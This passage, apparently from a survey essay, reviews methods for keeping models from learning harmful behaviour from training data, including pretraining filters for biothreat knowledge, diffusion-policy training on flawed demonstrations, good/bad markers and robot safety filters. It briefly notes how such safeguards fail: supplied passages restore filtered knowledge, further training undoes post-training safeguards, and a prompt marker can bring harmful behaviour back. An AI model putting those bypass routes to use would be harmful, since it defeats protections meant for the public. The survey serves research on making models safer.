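Most of the demonstrations in Bedi's experiments were bad, but when harm is rare, only a small share of the recordings are harmful. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the cart's walkway entries and wrongly flags 5% of safe runs. From 1,000 recordings, it would remove 19 of the 20 walkway entries and 49 safe runs, cutting the harm rate in the data from 2% to about 0.1%. If the harmful behaviour appeared in only 1 in 10,000 recordings, the same classifier would discard about 50,000 safe recordings from a million to remove 95 harmful ones. That loss would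 matter most if the discarded safe recordings were mainly near misses and emergency stops, which can look much like accidents.

### Filtering pretraining text

Developers of language models have to filter far more data than anyone could read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether they could keep models from learning about biological threats. They designed a filter with two stages:

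1. A word list flags documents that contain at least two specialist terms. About 92% of pretraining documents pass without further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, decides which of the flagged documents to remove.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

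O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text and tested them on harmless questions related to the subject. When the models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The removal also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training did.

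But the filtered models did well on questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal activity on the subject prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

Filtering seems to work less well for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that Maini and co-authors had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to retrain into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies that require no special knowledge, such as rudeness. Entering the walkway is more like a tendency, because a cart that can steer to +1 m already has most of the skill needed to reach +3 m.

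This distinction may explain why Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan posts to the training data made toxicity easier to correct later. Even a simple instruction to be respectful lowered the toxicity score on Real Toxicity Prompts from 46.1 to 24.8 for the model trained with 10% 4chan data, but only from 31.2 to 31.0 for the model trained without it. Models trained with more 4chan data were also better at recognising toxic text, but steering worked best when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the data.

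### Using flawed data only at some noise levels

Discarding a demonstration also discards whatever was good in it. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* instead keeps flawed demonstrations but restricts when the policy learns from them. Because diffusion policies learn plans at high noise levels and details at low ones, the method works as follows:

1. The engineer divides the data into a good set, which can be small, and a flawed set.
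2. The engineer chooses an upper and a lower noise threshold, either by trial and error or with a classifier that tries to tell noisy actions from the two sets apart. The upper threshold is the noise level at which the classifier can no longer do so.
3. During training, the policy learns from good demonstrations at every noise level, but from flawed ones only above the upper threshold or below the lower one.

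Above the upper threshold, the noise hides shaky movements. Below the lower threshold, the policy refines each action based mainly on the actions just before and after it, so a bad plan has little influence.

The paper compares this method with training on the good set alone and with naive mixing, which uses both sets at every noise level. In the maze, the good set had 50 smooth routes and the flawed set had 5,000 jerky ones. Jerkiness is the average squared acceleration. In a similar task, a robot arm had to move around obstacles. In the sorting task, a robot had to put red and blue blocks into the correct bins, and the flawed set had 200 demonstrations with the bins swapped.

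| Task and measure | Good set only | Naive mixing | Ambient Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: success | 57.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Maze: jerkiness | 31.9 | 62.2 | 31.0 |
| Robot arm: success | 46.0% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Robot arm: jerkiness | 3.9 | 42.7 | 31.4 |
| Sorting: blocks placed in a bin | 61.9% | 87.2% | 95.0% |
| Sorting: placed blocks in the correct bin | 98.6% | 26.0% | 98.2% |

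The sorting task most closely resembles copied harm, because its flawed demonstrations competently carried out the wrong plan. Naive mixing taught the policy to handle blocks better but also to put most of them in the wrong bin. Ambient Diffusion Policy kept the improved handling and almost always chose the correct bin. A cart trained this way might learn to steer smoothly from drivers who enter the walkway, but not learn to enter it.

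The method doesn't remove every flaw. A robot arm trained with it moved about eight times as jerkily as one trained only on good demonstrations. In the sorting task, the policy quickly began choosing the wrong bin when the lower threshold was raised too far. The method also can't yet handle differences in what the robot sees.

For a real robot that cleared a table, naively mixing data from many other robots produced policies too dangerous to test unless the researchers adjusted each dataset's weight. Ambient Diffusion Policy did at most 9% worse without such adjustments. This suggests the method is safer when the engineer doesn't know how much to trust each source, but the researchers did not count harmful actions.

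### Pushing the policy away from failures

A policy can also learn what to avoid from failed demonstrations. *CARF* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides failed runs into useful, critical and ambiguous segments, using a scorer that estimates how much each short sequence of actions advances the task. To train the scorer, it labels the steps of successful demonstrations with gradually increasing progress. It also creates artificial failures by changing the gripper's state at random moments, after which progress drops to zero.

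The scorer then rates segments of real failed runs. Useful segments have high scores and critical ones low scores, while the method ignores those in between. Zhao and colleagues train a flow policy with the loss

error on successful runs + 0.05 × *U* + 0.01 × max(*U* − *C*, 0)

where *U* is the policy's error in predicting the useful segments and *C* its error on the critical ones. If *U* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.2, the last term pushes *C* up until it reaches 0.5, and then the push stops. Without this limit, the policy could keep lowering its loss by making ever worse predictions of the critical actions.

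| Task | Successful runs only | All runs imitated | CARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block (simulated) | 38% | 32% | 48% |
| Put groceries in a cupboard (simulated) | 23% | 20% | 28% |
| Put an item in a drawer (simulated) | 62% | 53% | 69% |
| Hang a mug (real robot) | 50% | 35% | 85% |
| Cooking sequence (real robot) | 55% | 45% | 70% |

Imitating the failed runs lowered every policy's success rate, whereas CARF raised it. The real-robot figures come from only 20 runs each, so their exact values are uncertain. On the mug task, imitating the useful segments without the push raised success to 70%, and the push alone raised it to 60%.

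CARF may fail to prevent harm mainly because it treats progress as good behaviour. A driver who smoothly passes the obstacle by driving on the walkway has completed the task, so CARF would imitate the whole run. To prevent this, an engineer would need a scorer that detects danger as well as failure. The current scorer also divides tasks into stages based on when the gripper opens and closes, which wouldn't work for driving.

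### Learning the behaviour under a label

Another approach is to let the model learn the harmful behaviour but prompt it for the good behaviour. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic classifier to mark each sentence in the training text as good or bad. The model learned to predict each kind of sentence after its marker. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker.

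With ordinary training, the model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with markers reduced this to 0.0011. Discarding toxic documents also helped, but the markers gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability. They also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction. The models had only 124 million parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

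Markers work only as well as the classifier that assigns them. Suppose it marks 15 of the cart's 20 walkway entries as bad but marks the other five as good. These five make up 0.5% of the 985 recordings marked good, so a perfect imitator asked for good driving would still enter the walkway in 0.5% of runs. Discarding the 15 recordings marked bad would give the same rate, but marking them lets the model still learn from everything else in them.

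Later results are mixed. Li and colleagues tried two ways of adding toxicity labels to pretraining text. On the Toxigen prompts, the two methods reduced the toxicity score from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On Real Toxicity Prompts, which often lead a model towards toxic text, they reduced it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. A request for good behaviour may therefore have little effect when the rest of the prompt makes bad behaviour likely.

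*Ambient Diffusion Policy* reports that the robotics policy π0.7 also uses labels for data quality. In that paper's block-sorting experiment, restricting the noise levels still worked better than naive mixing, even when each demonstration was labelled with its sorting direction. A label can work well, as in chess, where the model Maia-2 avoids many of its blunders when set to a higher rating.

Labels also make the harmful behaviour easier to learn, because abuse that may be rare after an ordinary sentence is normal after a "bad" marker. Larger models should learn this pattern especially well. Anyone who can add the marker to the prompt can then bring the behaviour back.

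### Filtering actions at run time

A safety filter leaves the policy unchanged and checks its actions before the robot carries them out. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, designed one for diffusion and flow policies that work near people:

1. The filter turns the policy's next few actions into a smooth path.
2. It calculates every place that the robot and the person could reach in the next moments, allowing for measurement errors.
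3. The robot continues only if it could still stop before an unsafe collision. Otherwise, it brakes along its planned path.

The filter requires no labels on the demonstrations, but it does need a precise safety rule, reliable measurements of where people are, and known limits on how fast they can move. If these assumptions hold, it guarantees that the robot obeys the rule.

In three tasks on a real robot, unfiltered policies succeeded in 79% of runs but broke the safety rule at least once in every run. With the filter, they succeeded in 80% of runs and the researchers observed no violations. The policies had not learned from the demonstrations how to behave safely around a moving person, and the filter supplied that behaviour.

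Performance dropped more in simulation. Policies succeeded in 91% of runs with their usual controller, but in only 70% with the type of controller the filter needs, even with the filter off. Turning the filter on made little further difference, with success rates of 69% and 72% under two safety rules.

How the filter intervenes matters far more. Control barrier functions, a common alternative, replace an unsafe command with the closest safe one, which can push the robot off its path. In the same simulated tasks, policies with this kind of filter succeeded in only 4% of runs. They ended up in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, as did the video-game kart that could not recover after leaving its usual line.

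Zhao and colleagues also tried a gentler run-time method, in which a classifier trained on successful and failed runs steers the policy as it generates each action. On all five tasks, the steered policy did worse than one trained only on successful runs. They attribute this to the classifier having too few examples to separate good actions from bad precisely.

A braking filter would stop the cart at the edge of the walkway. In scenes where only 2% of runs head for the walkway, it would stop few runs. But when a lorry blocks the left side, 80% of runs would end in a stop, because the filter can't redirect the cart to the safe route at +1 m. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving hazards, which may get out of the way, and leave replanning around fixed ones to future work.

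### Recognising danger without reproducing it

Removing every harmful example can leave a model unprepared for danger. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a cloned policy trained only on successful runs still collided in 13.1% of its own runs. Its demonstrations contained no collisions, so the collisions must have come from imitation error, which filtering could not have removed. Most of them happened in a cluttered room that the policy had not seen in training.

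Wang and colleagues then used recorded collisions to train a second network that estimates how well each action will turn out. The policy still imitated only successful runs, but gave more weight to the actions that the second network rated higher. The collision rate fell to 10.9%, compared with 12.3% when the second network also learned only from successes. When they mixed the collisions into the data for both networks, the rate rose to 14.8%. The differences are small relative to the variation between trials, but they suggest that a policy can benefit from data on harmful actions without imitating them.

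Language models have a similar problem. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Longpre and co-authors in which filtering toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. A model needs to recognise abuse if it has to moderate a forum or respond well to an abusive user.

Keeping the harmful examples is risky because later training may hide a behaviour without removing it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further training on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that they could still produce it when prompted. The effect of filtering was much harder to reverse in the models of O'Brien and colleagues, at least for specialist knowledge.

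The better choice therefore depends partly on who controls the model. A robot's manufacturer can keep collisions in the training data, label them as bad, and make sure the robot always runs with the "good" label. If anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can't control which label users choose or what further training they do. Removal is then the stronger protection against dangerous knowledge, though it would do little to stop someone from retraining the model to be abusive.
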